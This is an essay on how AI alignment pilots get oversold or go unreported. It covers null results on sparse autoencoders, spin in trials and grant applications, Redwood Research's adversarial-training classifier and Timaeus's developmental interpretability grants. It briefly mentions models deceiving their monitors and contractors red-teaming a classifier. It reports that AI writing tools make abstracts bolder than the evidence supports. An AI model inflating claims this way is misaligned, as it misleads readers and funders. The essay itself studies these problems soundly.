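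One reason failed projects go unreported is that writing them up properly takes time the team could spend on a better idea, and the effort may be wasted if the people who matter don't read the result. Scher thinks the write-ups could take more time than they are worth even for the field as a whole.

He also points out that a failure provides almost no evidence about a technique unless the reader believes the team was competent. If a bug in the training code stopped a method from working, publishing the null result could discourage others from pursuing a good direction. Even competent teams get misleading null results when their pilots are small, as most did in the earlier example of a method with a true gain of 6 points.

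Some results are information hazards, meaning true information that could help someone do harm. A team that tried to make models more honest and instead found a reliable way to make them deceive their monitors might reasonably withhold the result. But Scher notes that a researcher who files a plan in a public registry and then publishes nothing may reveal that the result was dangerous. Other alignment work is private from the start and would never enter such a registry.

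Other reasons have more to do with reputation. *Challenges in publishing null results in a journal*, a Springer Nature survey across many fields, found that researchers' concerns included feeling like a failure, losing their peers' respect and damaging their careers. EA Funds describes its new Transformative AI Fund as "tolerant of failure", which may ease such worries among its grantees, though someone still has to write up the results. Scher suggested small grants for these write-ups, but concluded that the full registry was probably not a good idea, given its costs and chances of success.

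### Null results published since 2025

The best-known recent null results in alignment concern sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a model's internal activity into many separate signals, each of which researchers hope will match a concept people can recognise. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether the tool helped to detect harmful requests, including some disguised in ways the detector had not seen in training. A linear probe, a much simpler classifier, was nearly perfect. Detectors built on the sparse autoencoder's signals did worse on the unfamiliar requests, and further training on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team gave this kind of research lower priority and suggested that the field had over-invested in it. They published the findings as informal notes because they did not think the work suited a paper.

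*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (2025) describes another null result that nearly looked like a success. The researchers tested the same tool, sparse autoencoders, on 113 classification tasks and repeatedly got promising results that disappeared when they looked harder for a good alternative method. When they let the sparse autoencoder method use a whole passage instead of only the end, the share of comparisons it won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. That share fell to 8.7% when they gave the competing method the same advantage. They had wanted sparse autoencoders to win, and they reported that their conclusions were much more negative than in a post a few months earlier.

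That null result is still open to interpretation. One reader objected that even a perfect sparse autoencoder might do worse in this comparison, partly because the researchers used the same layer of the network for every task. Publishing the result made this debate possible, and other teams have since added evidence. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites a growing number of negative results. In its own test on artificial data with known features, three of four leading designs found only 7 to 9% of those features.

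These null results had a ready audience because many researchers were already working on sparse autoencoders. A failed pilot in a little-known direction attracts less interest, although the next funder may need to know about it. In *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)*, Adam Newgas (2025) described three of his small projects, including an unsuccessful search for the mechanism language models use to multiply. He chose only projects that "still have something to say". One commenter replied that projects with write-ups and code hardly counted as failures, and asked about the ones that had been abandoned earlier. Other readers complained about the word "failed", so Newgas called his next batch "minor" in *My minor AI safety research projects Q3 2025*.

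The Alignment Journal, which began inviting submissions in 2026, is seeking more negative results. Its examples are mostly theoretical, such as impossibility theorems, counterexamples and failed attempts to formalise an idea. The journal could encourage researchers who, like the fifteen in the survey programme, expect rejection. It would do less for those who have moved on to other work. Jess Riedel, one of its managing editors, thinks that tackling selective reporting would require preregistered experiments across many journals. The journal also rejects, without review, papers on training techniques that lack a principled basis and rest mainly on performance scores. A team whose new training method failed to raise a safety score would probably have to publish the result elsewhere.

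## How an ambiguous result is written up as promising

The lie-detection probe described earlier beat a text monitor on only two of five tasks, and its small average gain could easily be luck. The team writing it up could make the result look promising in several ways without changing any numbers, and most of these are easy to do by accident.

### Choosing the measure, the tasks and the rival

Suppose the team planned to judge the probe by its accuracy but also recorded nine other measures, including how quickly it flagged lies. An accurate report might read, "Accuracy barely changed. The probe did flag lies sooner, which we had not planned to test." If the team switches its success measure to speed after seeing the data, the report might instead read, "Our probe flags lies in half the time." Speed may well matter, and a surprise is worth reporting. But if the ten measures are independent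 and the probe truly improves none of them, there is a 22% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant gain.

Readers can spot the switch only if they know the original plan. *Overinterpretation of findings in machine learning prediction model studies in oncology* could not check cancer-prediction studies against their protocols or registrations, because the studies did not report any. It had to compare each paper's methods section with its results section, and researchers can write both after seeing the data. A funder usually has the original application, but that helps only if the team named a measure in it.

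A write-up can also stress only the tasks with favourable results. "The probe won on two of five tasks, both with long conversations" becomes "The probe catches lies in long conversations, where text monitoring struggles." The two wins are modest evidence for this claim if the team predicted the pattern before the experiment, but much weaker evidence if it noticed the pattern afterwards, because five tasks form ten pairs and almost any pair has something in common.

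The team can also make a new method look good by choosing a weak baseline, the existing method it is compared against. For example, a probe might do little better than a well-tuned text monitor but catch twice as many lies as a keyword filter. The team can then report only the second comparison.

*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) examined 76 papers that claimed machine learning beat a standard numerical method at solving the equations that describe moving fluids, and found that 60 (79%) used a weak baseline. Many compared a fast but rough machine-learning solver with a slow, highly precise standard one, although the standard solver also runs faster when its user accepts a rougher answer. Others used an inefficient standard method. Three papers gave the weaker comparison in the abstract and a stronger one only in the results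 section or an appendix.

McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons, mostly from highly cited papers, with stronger baselines, and the standard method won seven. Across the whole set, papers with fair comparisons tended to report smaller gains, so the most impressive claims deserved the most suspicion. Choosing a weak baseline can be an honest mistake, since finding the best standard method takes expertise that a newcomer to the field may lack. A team exploring a neglected alignment direction may be in the same position. The researchers who tested sparse autoencoders on 113 tasks nearly made this mistake, but avoided it by giving the competing method the same advantages.

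### When there is no good number to report

A team with no favourable result can describe its activities instead of its findings. For example, it might replace "We found no reliable advantage over text monitoring" with "We ran 400 experiments, released an open-source toolkit and presented at two workshops." The toolkit may be valuable, but a hard-working team can produce the same list whether its research direction is good or bad.

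A team can also present a null result as a reason for more work. It might find no clear gain in a test too small to detect a modest one, then write, "These encouraging early results show the need for a larger study." A larger study is sometimes the right next step, but a funder learns something from the recommendation only if a different result would have led the team to recommend stopping.

*The reporting of pilot and feasibility studies* covers 111 small preliminary trials published in leading dental journals from 2017 to 2020. None reported progression criteria, the targets set in advance that decide whether work continues, changes or stops. Researchers said a future trial was needed in 83% of the reports, but said they intended to run one in only 9%.

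Finally, a team can claim that its result applies to advanced AI without having tested this. "The probe detected some of the lies we told a small model to tell" becomes "The probe offers a way to catch deception by superhuman AI." Many of the systems that alignment researchers worry about do not exist yet, so reports normally explain why a result might carry over to them. This becomes overselling when the team presents the hoped-for use as something the pilot showed. Results can fail to carry over, as happened when the weak-to-strong method lost its measurable gain in a commercial model.

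AI research in general often makes claims that go beyond the models tested. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. It estimated that 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" as a category instead of the specific models tested, and the odds of such a claim rose by about 23% with each year of publication. Many of these claims may be pessimistic, such as "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", so the figure measures overgeneralisation, not optimism. Gringras and Salahshoor blame reporting norms and incentives, and explicitly do not accuse individual researchers of bad faith.

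### Spin in medical trials

Medical researchers have measured spin in detail, partly because a clinical trial normally names a primary outcome, the measure that decides whether the treatment worked. An auditor can find the trials that showed no significant effect on that outcome and check how they were written up. Boutron and colleagues (2010) did this for trials published in December 2006 in *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results*. Among 616 reports, they found 72 with a clear primary outcome and no statistically significant difference on it. They counted as spin any reporting strategy that highlighted a benefit despite that result, or distracted readers from it, whatever the motive.

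| Part of the report | Reports with spin, out of 72 |
|---|---|
| Title | 13 (18%) |
| Abstract: results | 27 (38%) |
| Abstract: conclusions | 42 (58%) |
| Main text: results | 21 (29%) |
| Main text: discussion | 31 (43%) |
| Main text: conclusions | 36 (50%) |

Spin was more common in conclusions than in results, and more common in the abstract than in the matching part of the main text. Readers short of time often go straight to the abstract's conclusions, where spin was most common. In 17 of the 72 abstracts, the conclusions discussed only the treatment's effectiveness. The sample is small, so the true rate of spin in abstract conclusions could be anywhere from 46% to 70%.

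Later audits agree fairly well. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026) cites spin rates of 47% to 71%, depending on the medical field, for abstracts of trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis. The comparison is rough because auditors define spin differently, as *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, a review of 35 reports on spin, notes. The review also found that clinical trials had the highest rates of any study design.

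Spin seems more common when results are disappointing, which suggests that it is more than a general habit of writing confidently. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* covers 71 trials of treatments for a blood cancer. Spin appeared in 14 of the 22 reports on trials that missed their primary outcome, and in 9 of the 46 on trials that met it. After adjusting for funding, trial phase and other differences, the odds of spin were 85% lower when the trial had succeeded, though with so few trials the true reduction could be anywhere from 30% to 97%.

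The closest medical counterpart to an alignment pilot has an even higher rate of spin, but for a reason that may not apply to alignment. *Spin reporting is common in pilot and feasibility trials* found at least one type of spin in 88.4% of pilot and feasibility trials in hip and knee replacement. Doctors run such trials mainly to learn whether a larger trial is practical, for example whether enough patients will join, so the paper counted it as spin when a report emphasised the treatment's benefits over feasibility. An alignment pilot is often meant to look for a benefit, so a team that discusses one is not necessarily spinning its results.

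Spin can sway even experienced readers. The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* describes an experiment with 300 clinicians who had published, run or reviewed trials. Each received an abstract from a cancer trial with a nonsignificant primary outcome, and the half whose version contained spin rated the treatment as more beneficial.

None of these figures is a rate for alignment research. An alignment team doesn't have to name a primary outcome, and when it doesn't, an auditor often can't tell whether the pilot missed its target.

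### How machine learning researchers word their claims

Alignment researchers often publish in the same places as other machine learning researchers, so evidence from those papers is more directly relevant. In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built a tool that compares each claim in a paper's abstract and introduction with the evidence in the rest of the paper, then scores the claim from 0 (well supported) to 1 (clearly overstated). They built it using 10,641 claims from papers submitted to two leading conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS.

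A test of the tool used four wordings of one finding, that a model's numerical representations of sentences moved towards a central point during training. The tool gave 0.1 to the claim that observations "suggest" this movement is one of several processes at work. It gave 0.2 to a plain statement that the representations move towards the centre, and 0.6 to a version that called the movement "consistent" and added an untested benefit. The claim to have formally proved the movement scored 0.85, because the evidence was only measurements and graphs. The scores are only a guide, since their agreement with two human experts on a sample of 30 claims was 0.62, where 1 would be perfect.

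In *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, Qiu, Chen and Li (2025) measured how boldly papers word their claims. Bold wording can simply reflect strong results, so they had a language model write 30 alternative abstracts for each of 8,485 papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2025, using only the paper's methods and results, in styles from cautious to visionary. Another model then judged whether the real abstract made stronger claims than each alternative. They found that the strength of the wording rose sharply after 2023.

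They attribute most of the rise to AI writing tools. They estimated that AI had written 20.9% of the text in the most boldly worded tenth of abstracts from 2024 and 2025, compared with 9.0% in the most cautious tenth. For two-thirds of the styles they asked a language model to imitate, its text was bolder than the human-written originals. A researcher who asks an AI system to polish a pilot report may therefore end up with stronger claims than intended, and may not notice.

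Papers with bolder abstracts did not get better scores from the conference's reviewers, who read the whole paper, but they were cited more later. Among papers with the same review score, field and year, each extra point of rhetorical strength was associated with about 24 more citations, compared with about 89 for an extra point from the reviewers. These are correlations, and a bold abstract is not always an overstated one, but the pattern fits the idea that wording matters most to people who read only the summary.

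### Redwood Research's injury classifier

The best-documented case in alignment is a 2022 project by Redwood Research, a non-profit lab founded the year before. The team wanted to make an AI system that, as far as they could tell, would never make a certain kind of mistake. They chose a simple task in which one language model continued short passages from stories and a second model, the classifier, had to reject any continuation in which someone got hurt. Injury stood in for the catastrophes that a much more powerful system might cause.

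In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used adversarial training, which means searching for a model's failures and training it on them. They hired contractors to look for injuries that the classifier missed, and gave them software tools to help. The team described the work as exploratory. It was bigger than a typical pilot but served a similar purpose.

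The blog post announcing the results said adversarial training had made the classifier more robust to the kinds of attack the team tried, without harming its ordinary performance. It presented the work as progress towards techniques that might substantially reduce the risk of deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals.

The results were weaker than the write-up suggests. Without a filter, about 2.4% of continuations contained an injury. The original classifier, with a very strict cut-off, had already reduced the estimated rate to 0.003% before any adversarial training. After the training, the estimate was 0.002%, but every version of the classifier missed only two or three injuries in about 100,000 test passages, so the difference was not meaningful. The clearest gain was in the time contractors needed to find a failure when they deliberately searched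 for one with the tools, which rose from 13 minutes to 26.

Some readers credited adversarial training with the whole fall from 2.4%, although the original classifier and the strict cut-off had achieved nearly all of it. The post itself stated that adversarial training had not helped on ordinary passages and that the error bars were large. One reader asked whether the project had worked, given that attackers needed only twice as long. A team member replied that he had hoped for more and that they had a long way to go.

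Readers also questioned a comparison that made the contractors' tools look very powerful. The post estimated that finding one failure would cost about $10,000 by checking random passages and about $8 with a contractor using the tools, making the tools roughly 1,000 times cheaper. A reader objected that contractors without the tools would also do far better than random checking, because they would be looking for failures on purpose. In an informal test that Ziegler and colleagues describe in the paper, one contractor was about ten times as fast with the main tool, but found only one failure without it. When the team later made a direct comparison, the tools made contractors about twice as fast. The estimated advantage had dropped from 1,000 times to 2, mostly because the baseline was fairer, though the team guessed that it would be larger for more blatant failures.

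In a September 2022 follow-up, the team wrote that they had fallen well short of their goal, and that adversarial training had not reduced the failure rate on random passages or eliminated egregious failures. After publishing the paper, one of them had taken about 40 minutes to find a passage with an unmistakable, gruesome death that the classifier scored as almost certainly harmless. The team concluded that the tone of the first post had been "too positive", said they regretted giving a misleading impression, and added a note to the top of that post.

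The team did not think the result was cleanly negative either. Adversarial training might have worked better with different choices, since they had used small models, updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the final tools, and trained it mostly on borderline injuries instead of blatant ones. But they also suspected that much of the robustness they had measured came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of their own attacks. The result was therefore ambiguous, and the team still considered the approach one of the most promising. They moved on to simpler tasks where they expected to learn faster. They called for more work on adversarial training in both posts, but in the second the team stated plainly what had failed.

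Commenters praised the correction. One called the project reasonable and welcomed the team's willingness to present its research in an unflattering light. Another hoped the field could become a place where people who overstate something can say "oops", learn from it and move on. The same commenter thought Redwood had not made a similar error since.

The public record shows that the team overstated its result and later corrected it, but not that it wrote the first post to win funding. Some of Redwood's critics have argued that it had little incentive to publish for funders, because its main funder, Open Philanthropy, could already see its plans and thinking directly. The case is so well documented largely because the team corrected itself in public, so it can't show how often other alignment teams overstate their results.

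## Why renewal applications reward optimism

Redwood Research's main funder may have known the lab so well that one blog post made little difference. Most teams that finish a pilot have to persuade a funder who knows far less about their work, and their jobs may depend on succeeding.

### What the applicant stands to lose

The team with the lie-detection probe honestly gave its idea one chance in three. Its $40,000 will soon run out, and if the renewal application fails, its members will have to find other work and drop a research direction they believe in. When Timaeus applied for $670,000 in 2024, about three-quarters of the budget was for staff. A team may also have to make its case several times. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* describes a game of "funder chicken", in which each funder holds back, hoping another will pay.

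The team's rivals are under the same pressure. Suppose funders have learnt that applicants usually claim twice their real chance of success, so they halve every estimate. A rival whose idea also has a one in three chance claims two in three, and the funder correctly infers one in three. If the honest team writes "one in three", the funder infers one in six. Unless the funder can tell which team is honest, the honest team loses to a rival whose idea is no better.

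Funders will also struggle to catch an exaggeration. If they reject the application, probably nobody will run the larger experiment that would test the team's claims. If they fund it, the result arrives a year or more later, and a disappointing result is only weak evidence of exaggeration, because most unfamiliar directions fail even when the team described them accurately. Funders who practise hits-based giving expect these failures and can't easily tell which ones were oversold.

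Alignment is a small field, so a team that hopes to keep applying for grants has a reputational reason not to mislead the people who will read its next application. That reason is weaker when the team has two months' salary left or when the evaluators change between rounds.

### Promotional words and funding decisions

The measurements of optimistic language in applications come from medicine and general science. Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022), in *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts*, examined 901,717 abstracts of successful applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research funder, from 1985 to 2020. They identified 139 adjectives that applicants often used for promotion, such as "novel", "groundbreaking" and "robust". They counted a use as promotional if removing the word, or replacing it with a neutral one, would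 not change the information in the sentence.

In 1985, 72% of the abstracts contained at least one of these adjectives, and by 2020 97% did. The overall proportion of adjectives hardly changed, so applicants were not simply using more of them. "Novel" gained the most, while "important" and "major" became less common. NIH partly invites this language by telling reviewers to score a proposal's significance and innovation, so an applicant who never calls the work innovative fails to address one of the criteria.

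Researchers may carry the same promotional language over into their papers. *Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications* (Millar, Batalo and Budgell, 2023) found that 133 of the 139 adjectives also became more common in journal abstracts reporting NIH-funded work, and that these trends correlated with those in the applications. Both trends could also reflect a wider fashion for such language.

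Millar and colleagues had only successful applications, so they could not tell whether the words helped anyone win. Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024) studied rejected applications as well in *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science*. They had 13,520 applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder that approved 16.8% of them, and 3,210 applications from one leading US university to NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most other sciences. For each application, they calculated the percentage of words that were on Millar and colleagues' list.

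They then compared success rates, adjusting for differences between applications such as the applicant's publications, citations, previous grants, age and gender, and the proposal's length, readability and budget. They also adjusted for the year, subject area and type of grant.

At the foundation, each extra percentage point of promotional words was associated with 46% higher odds of funding, equivalent to a chance of about 23% instead of the average 16.8%. A percentage point is a big change because promotional words made up 1% of the typical proposal. Doubling that share would mean adding nearly 30 such words to a proposal of average length. In the US federal sample, the association was weaker, at about 34% higher odds per percentage point, equivalent to a chance of about 30% instead of the average 24%. That estimate is also less certain because the sample was much smaller.

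These correlations do not show that the words won the grants. Peng and colleagues could not adjust for everything reviewers saw, most obviously the strength of an applicant's early results. A team with an excellent pilot has good reason to write "robust" and "promising", and reviewers may fund it because of the data. Some words on the list, such as "international" and "experienced", can also simply describe a team.

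Peng and colleagues argue that promotional language may be informative. Foundation proposals with more of it tended to combine earlier research in more unusual ways and, when funded, led to papers in more highly cited journals. But this measure of novelty did not predict which proposals won funding, so novelty is unlikely to explain the link between promotional language and funding.

Peng and colleagues also swapped the promotional words for neutral synonyms. When they replaced all of them, a language model rated about nine in ten of the federal proposals as less positive. No human reviewer read the two versions, so the test can't show that anyone would have decided differently, and Peng and colleagues call for direct causal tests. For example, reviewers could read the same application in two wordings, as clinicians did with the cancer abstracts, and decide whether to fund it.

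### What researchers admit

Other researchers have asked applicants directly whether they exaggerate. Conix, De Peuter and colleagues (2023), in *Questionable research practices in competitive grant funding*, surveyed people who had applied to or reviewed for Research Foundation–Flanders, a Belgian funder. Of the 704 usable responses, 541 came from applicants. Respondents answered on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (almost always).

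Three-quarters of respondents to a survey by Conix and colleagues admitted that in the past decade they had at least sometimes overstated their confidence in a proposal's predictions, and 28% answered 4 or higher, which the survey counts as regular. This was the most common practice in the survey, ahead of putting too little effort into reviewing other people's applications. It is close to overselling pilot results, but it concerns what a project will find rather than what a pilot has found. A renewal application normally contains both kinds of claim.

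The true figure could be higher, since the questionnaire made clear that these practices were questionable, and some people will have been reluctant to admit to them. It could also be lower among researchers in general, because Conix and colleagues did not sample randomly. They say it is widely known that overstating confidence has minor consequences or none.

They had expected researchers who used more of these practices to win more grants, but found no such link. That is some comfort, although the test combined applicants' and reviewers' practices and relied on people's own estimates of their success rates, so it can't show whether overstating confidence in particular helps applicants win grants.

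*Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact*, by Chubb and Watermeyer, examines the statements in which applicants in the UK and Australia predicted how their research would benefit society. According to Times Higher Education, the researchers interviewed 50 senior academics at two universities, one in each country. Some interviewees called the predictions "charades" or "made up stories", the researchers write in *Academics admit feeling pressure to embellish possible impact of research*, published in The Conversation.

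Fifty people at two universities are not enough to estimate how often applicants oversell. The task also made overselling unusually tempting, because funders were asking for forecasts that nobody could make with confidence. A pilot team's data limit what it can claim about the experiment, but the team has much more freedom when it predicts how the method will perform on future AI systems.

In *Grant writing and grant peer review as questionable research practices* (2021), Conix, De Block and Vaesen argue that competition for project grants pushes researchers into breaches of research ethics, and they admit to having engaged in some of the practices themselves. *How Competition for Funding Impacts Scientific Practice* notes that many scholars of research integrity assume competition is the main cause of such breaches, but the survey and the interviews did not test that.

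### Applications written with AI

A polished application used to take weeks of work, and with AI tools it takes much less. For *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) obtained confidential NIH and NSF applications from two large US universities, including rejected ones. They estimated how much of each abstract AI had written by comparing its vocabulary with that of abstracts from 2021, before such tools were common, and with AI-rewritten versions of those 2021 abstracts. They then compared each researcher's proposals with one another, so that differences in ability between researchers would not distort the result.

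At NIH, proposals with high AI use were about 4 percentage points more likely to be funded than those with low AI use. At NSF, there was no significant link. These results are correlations. Researchers might, for instance, use AI most heavily on the proposals they also give the most attention in every other way.

Proposals with more AI-written text also resembled recently funded work more closely. Among the awards, high AI use was associated with a drop of four or five points on a 100-point ranking of distinctiveness. Rewriting the 2021 abstracts with AI barely changed their scores, which suggests that the ideas had become more alike, not just the wording. This should worry a funder who pays for pilots to explore neglected directions.

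*LLM Signals in Funded Grants* (Naser, 2026) searched 221,425 successful applications for words and phrases that AI tools overuse. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, their frequency rose by 52% at NSF, 27% at NIH and 54% at UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). Average sentence length and abstract length barely changed. In the latest quarters, the rate has fallen well below its peak at NSF and UKRI, but Naser warns that this doesn't necessarily mean researchers are using AI less, because newer models may use fewer of these words.

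Polished writing is therefore becoming a poorer guide to quality. *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (2026) points out that a coherent technical account and work plan used to be evidence of serious preparation, and that AI can now produce both. It also acknowledges that the same tools help people who write less well or are working in a second language. AI tools also tend towards bolder wording, which is an extra risk for pilot reports.

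### How Timaeus described its pilot

None of these studies examined alignment applications. Developmental interpretability, the research direction that Timaeus proposed in 2023, is one case with a public record to examine.

Training changes a neural network's internal numbers in many small steps, but some of its abilities appear abruptly. The team called these reorganisations phase transitions, by analogy with water freezing, and hoped to understand a finished network by studying them one at a time. It planned to detect them with tools from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that predicts such jumps in models like neural networks.

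In July 2023 Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, published a research plan with a section on why it might not work. They listed four possibilities:

- Only a small part of a network's important structure forms in phase transitions.
- Transitions happen so often that nobody can sort the important ones from the rest.
- Each transition involves most of the network, so it is no easier to understand than the whole.
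- The structures that form are too isolated from one another to add up to an understanding of the network.

The team proposed the first six months of this plan as a pilot on Manifund. It expected to "confirm" viability, but it also promised "a clear idea of whether developmental interpretability has legs", wording that suggests the pilot could fail. It also expected the agenda to yield concrete new alignment techniques within two years. Neither the plan nor the proposal set a threshold, such as the share of known structures that would have to form in phase transitions.

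Regrantors on Manifund gave the team about $143,000 in August 2023. When Timaeus announced its launch that October, it published the strongest criticism it knew of its research agenda, which was that nobody yet knew how common phase transitions were or whether they were a good target for alignment work. Later that autumn it received $455,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, to which it had already applied when it proposed the pilot. This first large follow-on grant came before the team's first progress report, so the report's wording cannot have won it.

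In that February 2024 report, Timaeus said its tools had detected sharp transitions in a very simple model. It also reported that two small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, developed in distinct stages. One had 3 million parameters and the other 50,000. The changes were not necessarily fast, so the team began to call them "developmental stages". Timaeus wrote that it had "validated the basic premises" of the agenda. It also disclosed that researchers had finished or mostly finished two of the four papers before it launched.

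Timaeus applied for renewal later in 2024. In the application, it recalled that it had set out to establish the viability of developmental interpretability and added, "This succeeded." In the same passage, it noted that larger models lacked the "sharp" transitions of smaller ones and stated that hidden stages were "common in larger more realistic models", citing the paper on the two small transformers. The team asked for $670,000 over eight months to apply its tools to safety problems and received $80,680.

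Timaeus closed the project in August 2026 with an account of all four proposed studies:

| Proposed study | What became of it |
|---|---|
| A safety test based on a model's internal workings as well as its behaviour | The team worked on it but did not publish it, partly because other researchers had independently developed some of the key ideas. Some of the rest went into a paper on model compression, which UK AISI funded. |
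| Backdoor detection | The team did not build a detector. Someone else succeeded with a closely related method. |
| Why safety training may hide bad behaviour instead of removing it | The team published a position paper, then a 2026 conference paper on correcting biases in the models that score answers during training. |
| Jailbreaking with very long prompts full of examples | The team did not do this study, but explored related questions in another project. |

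The team received 12% of what it asked for, so the unfinished studies are not evidence that it promised too much. But one interim forecast proved optimistic. The team reported that the first study was on track to finish by the end of March 2025, and never published it as planned.

The close-out is admirably candid. In it, the team goes through the original list item by item, credits outsiders and apologises for being late. Candour is less risky in a close-out than in an application, because the team is no longer asking for money, but it could easily have listed only the papers it published.

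### A shifted question or ordinary learning

A sceptic could argue that the question changed between 2023 and 2024. The team set out to learn whether enough of a network's important structure forms in phase transitions. When larger models turned out to lack sharp transitions, it looked for gentler stages, found some and declared success. But slow stages look rather like the first danger on its 2023 list, that networks acquire most of their structure gradually. Without a threshold, almost any mixed result could have counted as "viable".

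A defender could cite the same list in reply. In 2023 the team feared that change would be gradual, "with no particular discrete marker", but it did find markers. In some stages the local learning coefficient, a measure of the model's complexity, fell substantially while the model's performance hardly changed. In its 2023 plan, the team also called it a conjecture that the transitions in its theory were connected to the abrupt changes people see during training. On this reading, the team learned that "phase transition" was a misleading name, replaced it and told readers why.

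The defender has the better explanation for the change of name. The sceptic's point still applies to the word "common", since the paper cited for it studied two transformers, both tiny by commercial standards. "We found hidden stages in two small transformers" would have been a safer claim. Neither the progress report nor the renewal application went through the four dangers one by one. Doing so would have shown funders how many remained open. None of this shows bad faith, and the application included the main caveat.

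Outside researchers disagreed about the underlying theory. Joar Skalse's main complaint in *My criticism of singular learning theory* (2023) is that the theory does not explain why neural networks do well on data they have never seen. Skalse built a small artificial model in which the theory's complexity measure favours the answer that looks less plausible. A defender conceded in the comments that the theory had not solved this problem, that introductory posts could suggest otherwise, and that the criticism of the messaging was fair. But Skalse also thought the theory would probably help explain phase transitions and training, which the pilot studied.

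Dmitry Vaintrob's *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* raises a different problem. The theory is exact with unlimited data, but with realistic amounts its errors could be very large because neural networks have so many parameters.

Supporters had reservations too. Vanessa Kosoy, whom Timaeus listed among its endorsers, reviewed the plan by Hoogland and colleagues and called the agenda one of the most interesting in alignment. She doubted that phase transitions should be central to it, and thought the theory still needed a firmer link to how people train networks in practice. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, wrote in a comment on the renewal application that he was impressed by how well the team worked but sceptical of this type of theory, and that he had not had time to evaluate the research in depth. He also disclosed that he informally advised Timaeus and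 that its founder worked in his organisation's office space. In *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, Richardson later named the first grant among Manifund's best.

One of the application's confident forecasts proved correct. The team had expected no fundamental obstacle to using its tools on models with billions of parameters, and in an early 2025 review Timaeus reported that it had done so. By then it had about $2.5 million for the year, compared with an initial budget of $145,000. It has since merged into Resolution, which has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. In the same review, Timaeus wrote that its research had validated the science but had not yet established whether it would make AI safer.

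## What funders learn from grantees' own reports

A funder deciding on a renewal has the application and whatever it has learned from the team since the first grant, much of it by asking how things are going.

### Calls, forms and progress reports

When Open Philanthropy started making grants, it expected to review each one in depth and publish the results. Davis (2018), in *An Update to How We’re Thinking About Grant Check-Ins*, explained that it had dropped that plan because detailed reporting had taught its staff little and few grants had clearly succeeded or failed by the time they ended. Instead, a staff member would usually phone the grantee about every six months to ask what was working, what had been difficult and what the team planned next. These informal calls would play "a central part" in decisions about whether to renew a grant and for how much.

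Renewals also got a shorter process. Staff skipped the first round of approval, tried to answer the questions they had raised before the original grant, and scored the predictions they had made at the time. Scoring makes it harder for a grantmaker to forget what they had hoped for, but a score is independent of the team only if the evidence behind it is. Anyone can check whether a team released a working lie detector within a year, but a grantmaker who predicted that the team would show its approach is viable may have to rely on the team's own account.

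The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, still works in much the same way. According to its *Grantmaking Process*, it does not require formal written reports by default. Staff commonly ask for an update every six months, by phone or through a form. Some grants, especially small ones, have no check-ins, while a few have formal reporting. When a grant is due for renewal, staff investigate again and focus on progress since the previous grant. The document does not list scoring old predictions among the current steps, so outsiders can't tell whether staff still do it.

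Some grantees must write reports for legal reasons, but the people who decide on renewals may never see them. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pays out some of Coefficient Giving's grants, has to collect such reports. According to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*, Coefficient Giving typically doesn't see them, doesn't use them in renewal decisions, and encourages grantees to spend as little time on them as possible.

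The Long-Term Future Fund required progress reports. Its managers once said that every grantee had to document how they had spent the money, but that the fund evaluated past work in detail only when someone applied for renewal. Otherwise the managers looked back informally, mainly at grants that had been controversial or had gone unusually well or badly. They gave each grant a score from −5 to +5 but did not routinely make forecasts they could check later.

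Under this system, the fund looked hardest at the teams that wanted more money, and those teams had the most reason to sound hopeful. If a team's pilot failed and its members took other jobs, the team would send in a progress report and the fund might never follow up.

Funders can still learn of poor results from grantees' reports. One of the fund's managers later described losing interest in a type of speculative advocacy grant, partly because progress reports showed that such grants rarely succeeded. The same manager wanted the fund to publish more evaluations of its past grants, and said it had commissioned some but been unhappy with the results.

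### The case for light checks

Davis's main argument for light checks was hits-based giving. If a funder expects nine out of ten pilots to fail, one more failure is weak evidence about whoever chose it. Suppose one grantmaker picks directions that succeed 10% of the time and another picks directions that succeed 20% of the time. The second succeeds twice as often, but an evaluator would need the results of about 200 grants from each to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between them.

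Reviews also cost money. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers considered many of their grants too small to be worth evaluating in detail. Spending 20 hours on each of the fund's 820 grants would have taken one person about nine years. A review is useful mainly if it changes a later decision, and many grantees never ask for more money.

These are good reasons not to grade every grant, but they are much weaker when a team applies for renewal. The funder can infer little about the grantmaker's judgement from one failed pilot, but it may learn a lot about the research direction, which is what it paid to find out.

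Checking also costs less relative to the grant at that point. The lie-detection team from the earlier example spent $40,000 on its pilot and wants $600,000 more. An expert who charged $150 an hour and spent 20 hours examining the pilot would cost $3,000, which is 7.5% of the first grant but only 0.5% of the second. If an unjustified renewal would waste the whole $600,000, such checks would pay for themselves by preventing one unjustified renewal in every 200 applications.

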